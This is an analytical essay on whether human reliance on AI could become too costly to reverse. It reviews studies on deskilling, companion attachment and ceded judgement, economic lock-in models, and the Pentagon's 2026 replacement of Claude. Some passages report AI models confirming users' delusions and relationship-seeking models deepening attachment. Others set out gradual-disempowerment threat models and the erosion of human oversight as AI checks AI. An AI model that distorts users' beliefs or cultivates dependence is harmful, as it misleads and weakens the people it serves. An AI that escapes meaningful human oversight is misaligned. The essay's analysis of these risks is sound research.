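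Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to testing a controlled dose. They adjusted a model's internals to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and asked people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. Over a month this sadness rose in every group, by about 2 percentage points a week, and it rose faster when the model sought a relationship. Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking models, while the quality of the relationships declined over time. This pattern of a habit strengthening as it becomes less rewarding looks more like smoking than any other finding in this research does. But feeling sad at the end of a conversation is a mild symptom, and people feel it with friends too.

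Many users say their AI companions help them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness, at least temporarily, about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer worked better. In a third, students who used an AI companion designed for wellbeing felt better after six weeks than students without it.

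Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) also thought that their relationships with AI had done them good. One said that her companion's reminders helped her take her medication. Another stopped his medication and therapy because his companion helped him manage stress, and he too counted this as a benefit. Self-reports cannot show whether he was right. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that compared AI companion users with other people. The users' writing came to show more signs of distress in several respects, even though they also described feeling supported.

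### Handing over judgement

Sharma and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on people who let AI decide what to believe or do, drawn from 1.5 million conversations in one week of December 2025. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was that the AI might distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion about being under surveillance. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software.

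Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They found signs that users had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong. Most users who adopted false beliefs showed no regret and still held them. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

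The study does not compare using AI with going without it. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a partner might otherwise have asked a sister, read a horoscope or decided alone, and any of these could have led to a worse decision. The study also looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether a person's own judgement weakens over months of asking AI for advice.

### How far the evidence has come

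In 1950 the outcome was certain, because the patients had lung cancer, and the argument was over the cause. In the experiments on learning with AI, random assignment makes the cause fairly certain, but nobody knows how much a lower score on a same-day quiz will matter in ten years. One could therefore reasonably count the correction time for learning from about 2025. That period has not yet started for attachment or ceded judgement. Trials have shown what makes people attached to AI, but not that attachment harms them. The evidence on ceded judgement is a count of worrying cases, which is an earlier stage than Doll and Hill's comparison of patients with controls.

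Much of AI research, the field best placed to study these products, neglects deskilling and addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard found no paper on deskilling in the 2025 proceedings of the leading AI conferences, and only two on addiction. AI companies also say little about these harms in the documents they publish about their models. Chalkidis and Søgaard blame the companies' commercial incentives, the lack of legal obligations, and academics' habit of following industry. However, they searched only titles and abstracts at technical conferences. Doctors and psychologists publish elsewhere, and both colonoscopy studies, for example, appeared in medical journals.

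### What makes AI harder to judge than cigarettes

Lung cancer is one disease, and doctors recorded it on death certificates long before anyone suspected cigarettes. The harms that researchers look for in AI use include missed adenomas, unsolved fraction problems, loneliness and text messages that people regret sending, and these are not counted in any registry. Colonoscopy is unusual because hospitals already tracked how many adenomas each doctor found. Few employers measured how well their staff wrote or reasoned before AI arrived, so in most jobs there would be no baseline for measuring a later decline.

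Exposure to AI is also harder to measure than exposure to smoking. Doll and Hill could count a patient's daily cigarettes, but minutes with a chatbot are a much cruder measure. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people with the same assistant scored anywhere from very well to very badly depending on what they asked it to do. Liu and colleagues found that people who used the AI for hints did about as well afterwards as people without it, while those who asked for answers did worse. A useful measure would have to include how much of the thinking a person delegated.

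AI products also change faster than anyone can study their long-term effects. Apart from filters, smoking in 1964 was much the same as in 1950. Shen and Tamkin tested GPT-4o, and Liu and colleagues, publishing about three months later, tested its successor, GPT-5. By the end of a twenty-year study of either model, nobody would be using it. These changes matter less if the harm comes from missing practice, since a more capable model gives people even less reason to practise, but they matter more for attachment, because a company can make its chatbot warmer or cooler with an update.

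Smokers got pleasure from cigarettes, but AI also gets work done. Shen and Tamkin cite studies in which AI helped call-centre workers resolve 15% more problems and raised software developers' output by about 27%. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond them. Microsoft sells such tools, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but the less experienced Norwegian doctors did find more polyps with AI.

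Because of these benefits, a fall in AI use could itself do harm. Smoking prevalence was a good measure of success for tobacco control because less smoking means less harm. A comparable correction for AI would aim to reduce the uses that displace learning or judgement while keeping the rest, and nobody has a measure of that as simple as counting smokers.

### The case that there is nothing to correct

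Calculators are the usual counterexample to the claim that depending on a tool is harmful. Most people do less arithmetic by hand than their grandparents did and are no worse off for it. Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know mathematics. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly think that a shift in doctors' skills becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve what staff need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The limited evidence from Norway supports this view.

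Liu and colleagues answer that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, so handing over the early steps can block the later ones. This is convincing for schools, though their participants were adults recruited online, who had presumably learned fractions already. Bastani and colleagues' results are better support because they come from pupils. A calculator also does only arithmetic, while one chatbot can take over the arithmetic, the essay and the decision about which course to study. Someone who stops doing sums can practise reasoning on other tasks, but fewer such tasks may be left if AI handles most of what they find difficult.

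A more philosophical objection is that people should be tested with the tools they normally use. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a tool can become part of someone's mind if they rely on it and use it fluently. On this view, taking away a programmer's AI before a quiz is like taking away a short-sighted driver's glasses before a driving test. The argument works only while the tool is dependable and the person can notice when it goes wrong. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested debugging and code reading because programmers need these skills to supervise AI. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, people would still depend on the company that runs the AI, and would have a good deal to lose if the company changed or withdrew it.

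Higher output is often worth some lost skill, and an employer may reasonably prefer a programmer who finishes sooner to one who understands the library. The trade is harder to defend when output doesn't rise, as in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The harm from lost skill also tends to come in later years than the gain in output. Novices, who have the most left to learn, gain the most from AI at work, according to the studies that Shen and Tamkin cite. Good results with AI can keep them and their managers from noticing how much they still don't know. In the logic puzzles, people's scores with help overstated what they could do alone.

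Sceptics can also point out that the diagnostic manuals don't list AI addiction. But manuals are updated after research, and the ICD now recognises a gaming disorder that it did not include a generation ago. Chalkidis and Søgaard admit that nobody has good data on how common AI addiction might be. They cite a survey by Marriott and Pitardi of almost 600 users of AI friendship apps, in which loneliness and fear of being judged were associated with signs of addiction. The missing diagnosis is a fair reason to avoid the word "addiction", but it isn't relevant to lost skill or institutional reliance, which are not illnesses.

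The last objection is that people have always worried about new technology. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would weaken memory. Writing may have done so, but few people would give it up to get their memories back. More recently, people worried about video games, but Fang and colleagues cite research in which intensely involved players did better socially and emotionally than lonely people who played more casually, which suggests that heavy use is not always harmful. A history of false alarms is a good reason to demand strong evidence. For learning, that evidence comes from randomized experiments, whose results do not depend on how worried the researchers were. For companionship, the evidence is mostly correlations and self-reports, as it often was in earlier panics, so the objection is still strong there.

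### Harm that no trial of individuals can find

All of these studies measure individuals, so they don't show whether an institution has become dependent on AI. Suppose researchers gave AI to half the clerks in the housing office and measured how well each clerk could sort letters a year later. They might find some deskilling. But an office becomes dependent when it stops employing people who can do the work without AI, and the trial would prevent that by keeping half the clerks working without it, who could take over if the AI failed.

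Researchers could instead randomise whole offices, if enough offices agreed to go without AI for years. But all the offices would still recruit from the same pool of workers. If young people stopped training as clerks because most offices no longer wanted them, the offices without AI would also run short of clerks, and the comparison would understate the harm.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes how this could happen in software. AI does the routine work that companies used to give junior programmers, so companies hire fewer juniors, and those they hire learn less. A shortage of senior programmers appears only between 2030 and 2035, when the juniors of 2025 would have been ready for senior work. Hiring fewer juniors makes sense for each company as long as others keep training them. This is a forecast, and the evidence for its first step is modest. It includes a ten-week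 experiment with 32 students, in which those who relied more on AI learned less.

With AI, an organisation or profession could lose the ability to manage without it even if every individual is better off for delegating. Smoking had no real equivalent. A smoker's lungs suffered however many other people smoked, so doctors could find the harm by studying smokers one at a time. Sharma and colleagues expect something similar to the AI case at the level of society, if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone even when the teams' work reflects human values less well. Liu and colleagues go further and present their experiments as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but experiments in which people work on fractions for fifteen minutes cannot show a society losing control of its institutions. The evidence for that would have to come from organisations that have lost access to AI or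 tried to give it up.

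## How reliance on AI could become too costly to reverse

Reliance on AI probably becomes harder to reverse as it grows, mainly because employers who delegate work to AI stop training people to do it. But nobody has measured how fast the difficulty increases, and predictions that reliance will become irreversible are based on assumptions rather than data.

### How a worse technology can win and stay

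The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how people who each choose sensibly can get stuck with the worse of two technologies, an idea he first set out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). His main assumption is that a technology becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience and improve it.

Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events* (1989) contains an example that the economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*. An adopter of technology A gets a payoff of 10, plus 0.1 for each person who adopted A earlier. An adopter of B gets 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first person compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A, as does everyone after them. The first hundred people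 get a total of 1,495. They would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B, because B's payoff is higher than A's would be once more than 30 people have adopted it.

Changing course also gets more expensive. Someone who wanted to establish B would have to pay newcomers to choose it until it had enough users to attract people without the subsidy. With the same payoffs, the total subsidy grows as follows. The last column gives the number of newcomers who would have to arrive before their combined payoff was higher with B than with A.

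| Earlier adopters of A | Next adopter's payoff from A | Next adopter's payoff from B | Subsidy needed to establish B | Newcomers needed for B to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 63 | about 60 |
| 50 | 15 | 4 | 207 | about 110 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 435 | about 160 |

Switching always remains possible in this example, but after 100 adoptions it takes about seven times the original subsidy and is worthwhile only if about 160 more people have yet to adopt. A government that cared only about the next hundred people would therefore be right to stay with A.

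Puffert's main real-world example is the width of railway track, or gauge. The engineer George Stephenson copied the gauge of the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle, and over half of the world's railways still use it, although most engineers have favoured a wider one. The gauge has outlasted all the original equipment because track and wheels wear out at different times, so every replacement has to fit what is already there.

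For AI, option A could be letting a model do a task outright, and option B could be having staff do it with AI as a tutor or checker. B is slower at first but might work better once the staff are skilled. It is an assumption that B would be better in the long run, and it may be false in many jobs.

### Harms that show up late

Arthur's adopters know what each technology is worth when they choose, but David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early on, when they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). He gave the example of cars. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used them, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

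According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology becomes harder to control partly because groups with an interest in it grow up around it and resist control. AI may already have reached this stage. Good experiments on how it affects learning appeared around 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots.

Collingridge wrote that controlling a technology late is costly and slow. Tobacco control was both, and it still worked. His dilemma is therefore a reason to expect that correcting dependence on AI would be slow. For that dependence to become too costly to reverse, AI would need some feature that cigarettes lacked.

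### Why costly lock-in may be rare

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that markets seldom stay stuck with a choice much worse than an available alternative. If B is worth much more than A, somebody can profit by moving people to B. In Arthur's example, a company that owned B could spend 63 on early discounts and then charge for some of the 390 that the first hundred users would gain. The reward for ending lock-in grows with the loss it causes, so the most damaging cases should be the rarest.

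Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that people often call a choice a mistake when it was reasonable at the time, or when changing it now would cost more than it was worth. They count a choice as a market failure only if people could have known better and could have done better at an acceptable cost, and they think nobody has established a clear case. The most famous candidate is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived even though typists could switch to a better layout, Dvorak, and recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found that this claim came from dubious experiments, and they cite studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert replies that they never addressed the explanation for QWERTY's early success, which is that typing schools taught touch-typing only on QWERTY machines.

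Much of this is compatible with lock-in as defined here. If the housing office would not choose its AI system again but cannot afford to leave it, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that the office is right to stay, and they may be correct. But that doesn't help answer whether a correction can arrive in time.

It matters more whether anyone will pay for B while it is still cheap. Puffert says that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on two conditions, foresight and ways to coordinate people's choices. Both look weak for AI. Nobody owns human skill as a product, so no company stands to profit from subsidising it as a whole. An employer that pays to train a clerk can lose the clerk to a rival. The people who would benefit most from a supply of experts in 2045 include children who have no say in hiring today. Governments could pay on their behalf, as they already do for schools and medical training, so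 the obstacle is political as much as economic.

Other economists are less confident that markets correct themselves. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer conclude that markets with incompatible networks tend to end up with a single winner, and that rivals then often find it too hard to enter. They recommend policies that make products compatible. Making AI products compatible would end dependence on a single vendor, but it could deepen dependence on AI itself by making AI safer to rely on.

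### What makes delegation hard to undo

Lost skill is probably the easiest obstacle to reverse, at least for people who once had the skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after their AI was withdrawn. Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness after years of using autopilot, while other pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends more manual flying to maintain such skills. A few months of practice might be enough for someone returning to familiar work, though researchers have not yet measured how long recovery takes after relying on AI.

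Replacing people who never trained takes much longer. The forecast of a shortage of senior programmers implies that a beginner takes five to ten years to become senior. A company that noticed the shortage in 2032 and started hiring beginners again would wait until roughly 2037 to 2042 for them to reach that level. It might wait longer, because it would have fewer senior programmers to teach them.

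Training can also start to decline before AI can do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to translate better than any human within ten years has little reason to spend five years learning Japanese. If enough students think this way, the supply of translators shrinks even if AI disappoints, and employers then have to use AI because they cannot find enough translators. This mechanism is plausible and could be the most important one, but the paper argues for it from incentives and does not measure it.

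Organisations redesign their work around AI. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, suggests that a technology has become infrastructure when others organise their practices around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption. For example, once a housing office uses AI to answer letters within minutes, tenants may start using chatbots to write more of them. Going back to answering letters by hand would then take more clerks than the office ever had. Herrera's account is conceptual and contains no data on how common such changes are.

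A single office that could find staff might reverse its redesign around AI in a year or two. Reversal is harder when the office's contractors, courts and tenants all expect work at AI speed, because they would have to slow down together. Railways had the same problem with track gauges, but governments and events forced changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) notes that an Act of Parliament settled Britain's gauge dispute in 1846, and that the United States replaced more than twenty incompatible gauges with one after its Civil War. However, those railways were joining the majority standard, which is easier than leaving it.

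Financial interests could also make reliance on AI hard to reverse. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that investors are financing data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. The equipment itself creates little lock-in, because AI chips last only a few years and, according to Puffert, sunk costs preserve an inferior technology only until the machines wear out. Shareholders' interests create more, since anyone whose pension depends on technology shares has a reason to oppose rules that would cut AI use. But share prices can fall in a day, and a crash would weaken the companies' political influence. It would not restore the clerks the housing office had lost.

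Reliance on AI may be hardest to undo in checking AI's work. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 42% of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect diagnoses that they thought came from AI. Some of the Microsoft developers who used AI for work they could not do before presumably could not have judged the results without help. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, in which case inspectors would need AI to read what AI had written.

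An institution that wanted its inspectors to manage without AI would first have to train experts, which would again mean a delay of five to ten years. It would also have to accept less AI work until people could keep up, so it would lose output as well as pay for training. A correction that waits for inspectors to find the harm would be weakest here, because inspectors who rely on AI to check work might miss errors that the checking AI shares with the AI that did the work.

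### When quality falls as delegation spreads

Arthur assumed that a technology improves as more people use it. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) changes this assumption so that results get worse as more people delegate to AI. The model starts with five ways of using AI. They range from questioning every answer and adopting it only once the reasoning can be reconstructed, to accepting any answer without an obvious error. People change their habits according to how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how tiresome they find checking. Someone who values speed and notices few errors therefore ends up accepting nearly everything.

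Hila then writes the payoff from delegating as

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

where n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort it takes to get them, and r is what each delegator gains from every other person who delegates. In Hila's version P falls as n rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 1, quality starts at 10 and falls by 0.04 with each delegator, and r is 0.1. With 100 delegators, quality has fallen to 6, but each person's payoff from delegating has risen from 10 to 16, so people keep delegating while the work gets worse. If r were only 0.02, the payoff would fall to 8, and some people might go back to doing the work themselves.

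The result therefore depends on whether quality falls more slowly than the gain from joining others grows, and Hila measures neither. The paper is also inconsistent about quality. In the formula, quality falls from the start, but the text allows it to rise at first and fall only after delegation passes some threshold. If that threshold is high, society could delegate a great deal and still benefit.

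Hila also compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by delegating, no matter what others do, although everyone would be better off if they all checked. In Arthur's model, one big push towards B is enough because B then attracts people on its own, but in a prisoner's dilemma people go back to delegating as soon as enforcement stops. If AI reliance is mainly a prisoner's dilemma, a one-off campaign or settlement would not correct it, and regulators would have to enforce checking indefinitely.

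Hila also does not think lock-in is inevitable. A stubborn minority might keep checking, or institutions might require audits and records of where each piece of work came from. Lock-in might also break down on its own if errors multiplied until buyers could no longer tell good work from bad. Hila argues for each of these possibilities, but the paper contains no data to show which is most likely.

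### The "enrichment paradox"

Park and colleagues offer a more precise model, in which better AI can cause human capability to collapse. They call this the enrichment paradox, after an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilises a population. Their model's two equations describe how fast human capability (H) and the share of tasks people delegate (D) change. Both H and D run from 0 to 1.

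dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do themselves and forget at rate β in proportion to what they delegate. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing, but the small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them learn a little even if they start from zero knowledge. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when others delegate. The parameter γ sets how strongly they respond to the AI's advantage, and δ sets how strongly they respond to D̄, the average delegation among everyone.

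The equations form a loop in which people who delegate lose skill, so the AI's advantage over them grows and they delegate more. Unless AI is fully as capable as an expert, the system can settle in two states, one where people keep all their skill and delegate nothing, and one where they delegate everything and have no skill left.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who started with high capability and delegated little to AI. When AI capability, K, was below 0.80, the people's average capability stayed above 0.80. It dropped to 0.59 when K was 0.85, to 0.16 when K was 0.90 and to 0.05 when K was 0.95. They place the threshold for this decline at about 0.85. To estimate K for real models, they divided AI scores on four professional and academic tests by the scores of human experts. By this measure, AI had passed the threshold by March 2023, when GPT-4 averaged 0.86. GPT-4.1 averaged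 0.96 in April 2025. Park and colleagues add that the tests may overstate how well AI does real work.

For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose the forgetting rate that reproduces one observed decline. A rate can always be chosen to match a single decline, so the match does not test the model. One of the four declines, the one among the Polish colonoscopy doctors, may also have had other causes.

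A better test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The first equation, with three adjustable numbers, accounts for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores. But the technology tested was the internet, and nearly all of the scores predate ChatGPT. Park and colleagues also set D to each country's internet use, so they did not test the equation for delegation. The loop that causes the collapse depends on that equation, so the scores are no evidence for the threshold.

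The threshold comes from the simulation. Without random variation between people, the equations produce an abrupt change only when K reaches 1, the point at which AI matches a fully skilled human. Adding random variation lowers the collapse point to between about 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the settings Park and colleagues used. They call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

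The claim of irreversibility is weaker still. Park and colleagues say that people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 units of time without AI to regain half of it, and that a society that delegated to AI for ten years would need centuries to recover. They seem to have reached the figure of 2,000 by assuming that the very slow learning at the start continues throughout, but in their own equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation with their values gives about 92 units, and elsewhere they report a recovery time of 77.8.

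It is also unclear how long a unit of time is. Recovering half of a lost skill takes about 92 units at the learning rate the paper uses in this calculation (0.05), 350 at the rate it uses for the school scores (0.013) and 5 at the rate it uses to estimate forgetting (1). Some of the forgetting rates are per session, others per week or per month. The model therefore gives no usable estimate of how many years recovery would take.

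The model is more useful for showing why partial practice might not be enough. In one simulation with K at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final capability by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31, so they still lost most of their ability. They had to do 40% of tasks themselves to keep just over half of it. Real skills may need much less practice than this, as the pilots' hand-flying suggests.

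### When the means of correction depend on AI

People could use courts, tax offices and newspapers against smoking because none of these institutions needed cigarettes to function. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it could weaken the institutions people would use to correct it.

In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reason to keep people healthy and fairly content. If AI replaces much of this participation, strikes and boycotts lose force, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. These effects reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money to shape laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people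 and become richer.

People might not notice their growing dependence on AI, because they could be getting richer at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which output and living standards rise while humans control a shrinking share of the economy. Correction ordinarily starts when somebody observes harm, but incomes, the most familiar measure of well-being, would be improving. People might find only later that they could no longer afford land or energy because AI systems were outbidding them.

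This is the most serious version of the argument from tobacco, because it explains why a late correction might fail and not just be harder, but it is also the most speculative. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong the feedback is or how long it would take. They cite figures showing that labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, which suggests that earlier waves of automation did not start such a process. They argue that AI could be different because earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may be able to do nearly all cognitive work. If people do keep some essential role, they also keep some bargaining power.

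Barnett takes a less extreme view of dependence, even though he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of advanced AI. He lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI and rates how reversible each would be. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI, which he combines with public support for AI. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible.

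These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Barnett is asking only whether governments could stop companies from developing more powerful AI. His plan would let people keep using existing models that are not dangerous, so the housing office could keep its system. Dependence makes the plan hard to carry out because people fear the economic cost or look forward to better models. Getting the office to give up AI altogether would presumably be harder than stopping companies from developing more powerful models.

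Barnett also warns that there may be no visible point of no return, and recommends acting early for that reason. The warning seems right for dependence on AI, because lock-in would arrive at different times in different professions, and a profession might not discover that it had too few experts until it needed them. But because the timing is uncertain, lock-in could also be far away, and acting early could then mean giving up large benefits for nothing.

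In a paper published in August 2026, Jedlička criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving the social mechanisms too vague. He thinks they count the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but ignore the feedback that would slow it. People who lose work or status tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

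The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues specify several economic mechanisms, including competition between firms and the falling incentive to train, and they discuss why resistance might fail. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often brief, and he describes an opposing bloc of workers and suppliers who would defend AI because their living depends on it. He doesn't estimate which side would be stronger. But he is right that anyone forecasting irreversible decline has to explain why people would fail to stop it, especially while they still had votes and jobs.

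He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries, because the United States, the European Union and China regulate it differently. That would make some forms of lock-in easier to escape. If German hospitals kept training radiologists to read scans without AI, a country that had stopped could hire German radiologists as teachers instead of rebuilding the profession from nothing.

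## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

People who lose an AI system usually replace it with another one, so the withdrawals so far show how hard it is to switch suppliers but tell us very little about how hard it would be to work without AI. In the largest case, the Pentagon took about seven and a half months in 2026 to replace Anthropic's Claude with models from Anthropic's rivals.

| What users lost | For how long | What they could use instead |
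|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Four weeks | Other AI tools, or ChatGPT through a foreign connection |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | A few days, for paying users | OpenAI's newer model |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Indefinitely, after a phase-out | Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 19 days | Older Claude models and rival models |

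### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only leading model on the military's classified networks. One reason, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), was that Claude was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplies much of the Pentagon's computing. Staff used Claude to search large datasets and write software. It was also used in the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform from the software company Palantir.

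Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Pentagon contractors from doing business with the company and allowed six months for a handover to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The handover was therefore due by the end of August.

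People close to the work expected replacing Claude to be slow and unpleasant. A senior official had predicted an "enormous pain" in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Defense One's sources thought it would take at least three months, and possibly twelve or more. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

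At first many staff resisted. Some delayed replacing Claude because they were still building automated routines with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to stall, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Claude stayed in use, including in operations against Iran, so the order did not suddenly leave the military without AI.

Substitutes arrived over the next few months. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). On 31 August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified AI work had moved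 off Anthropic, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact.

Both men had reasons to report success. Michael had publicly defended the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and Palantir sells Maven. Two weeks after Sankar's interview, Toh and Mullins (2026) published an opinion article, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, in which they doubted that the military had found an adequate replacement or fully removed Claude. But the reports of difficulty they cite date from March, when the phase-out had barely begun. Michael's and Sankar's later statements are probably right that the move is complete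 or nearly so, but they are less reliable on how smoothly it went.

If so, the Pentagon missed its own deadline by several weeks but finished well ahead of the longest forecasts. People who rely on a system may overestimate how long it takes to replace, so predictions of lock-in call for some caution. But the Pentagon was an unusual customer, because it had a public quarrel to win and controls the certification process that Saunders expected to be slow.

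### What the change cost

The losses staff described in March were mostly work they had built around Claude. Developers would lose the agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data. Palantir had used Claude to write instructions and routines for Maven and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Saunders called the cost of replacement substantial and said productivity would fall, but gave no figure for either.

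Opinions of the new models differ. In March a contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Both could be right, since the companies had released new models in between.

At the September conference where Michael spoke, an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the government portal, which did not allow staff to build agents or connect AI to their email. Those limits would slow people down whichever company supplied the model, so the comparison doesn't measure what the Pentagon lost by giving up Claude.

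### More AI, from more companies

The Pentagon responded to trouble with one AI supplier by looking for more. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and military commanders began calling small AI companies that had struggled to get their attention. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investment firm stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it with another service. Michael concluded that the mistake had been relying on a single model and that the remedy was to have several.

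In 2018, Google left Project Maven, the programme that later produced the Maven Smart System, after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins recount that Palantir quickly took over the contract. The military continued to automate its intelligence work.

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, some of its staff were becoming more reliant on AI. One official at the September conference had told subordinates to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted to force people to learn a new skill, which is a sensible aim. But if every draft goes through AI, nobody in the team practises finishing work without it. Having several suppliers makes such a rule safer to adopt.

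In February, the Pentagon depended so heavily on Anthropic that one official recalled a "whoa moment" when its leaders realised it (Ma 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). By October it had largely ended its dependence on that vendor, but its need for AI in general was at least as great as before, and no part of the phase-out tested whether that need could be reduced.

Sankar gave an idea of how large that need might be in the interview described in Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. He said that planning a thousand strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. At eight hours a day and five days a week, that is a reduction from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar sells the software, so the comparison may be generous. If it is even roughly right, commanders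 who gave up AI would have to find dozens of trained planners for a job that now takes one, or plan far fewer strikes. They could find those planners in 2026, when many people who planned by hand are presumably still serving. It would be much harder after those people had retired without training successors.

The court that upheld the ban in September also assumed that military operations rely on AI. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority cited Hegseth's warning that models with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Using several companies' models reduces the risk from one of them refusing a task, but it doesn't help if they all fail together or if staff can no longer tell when the models are wrong.

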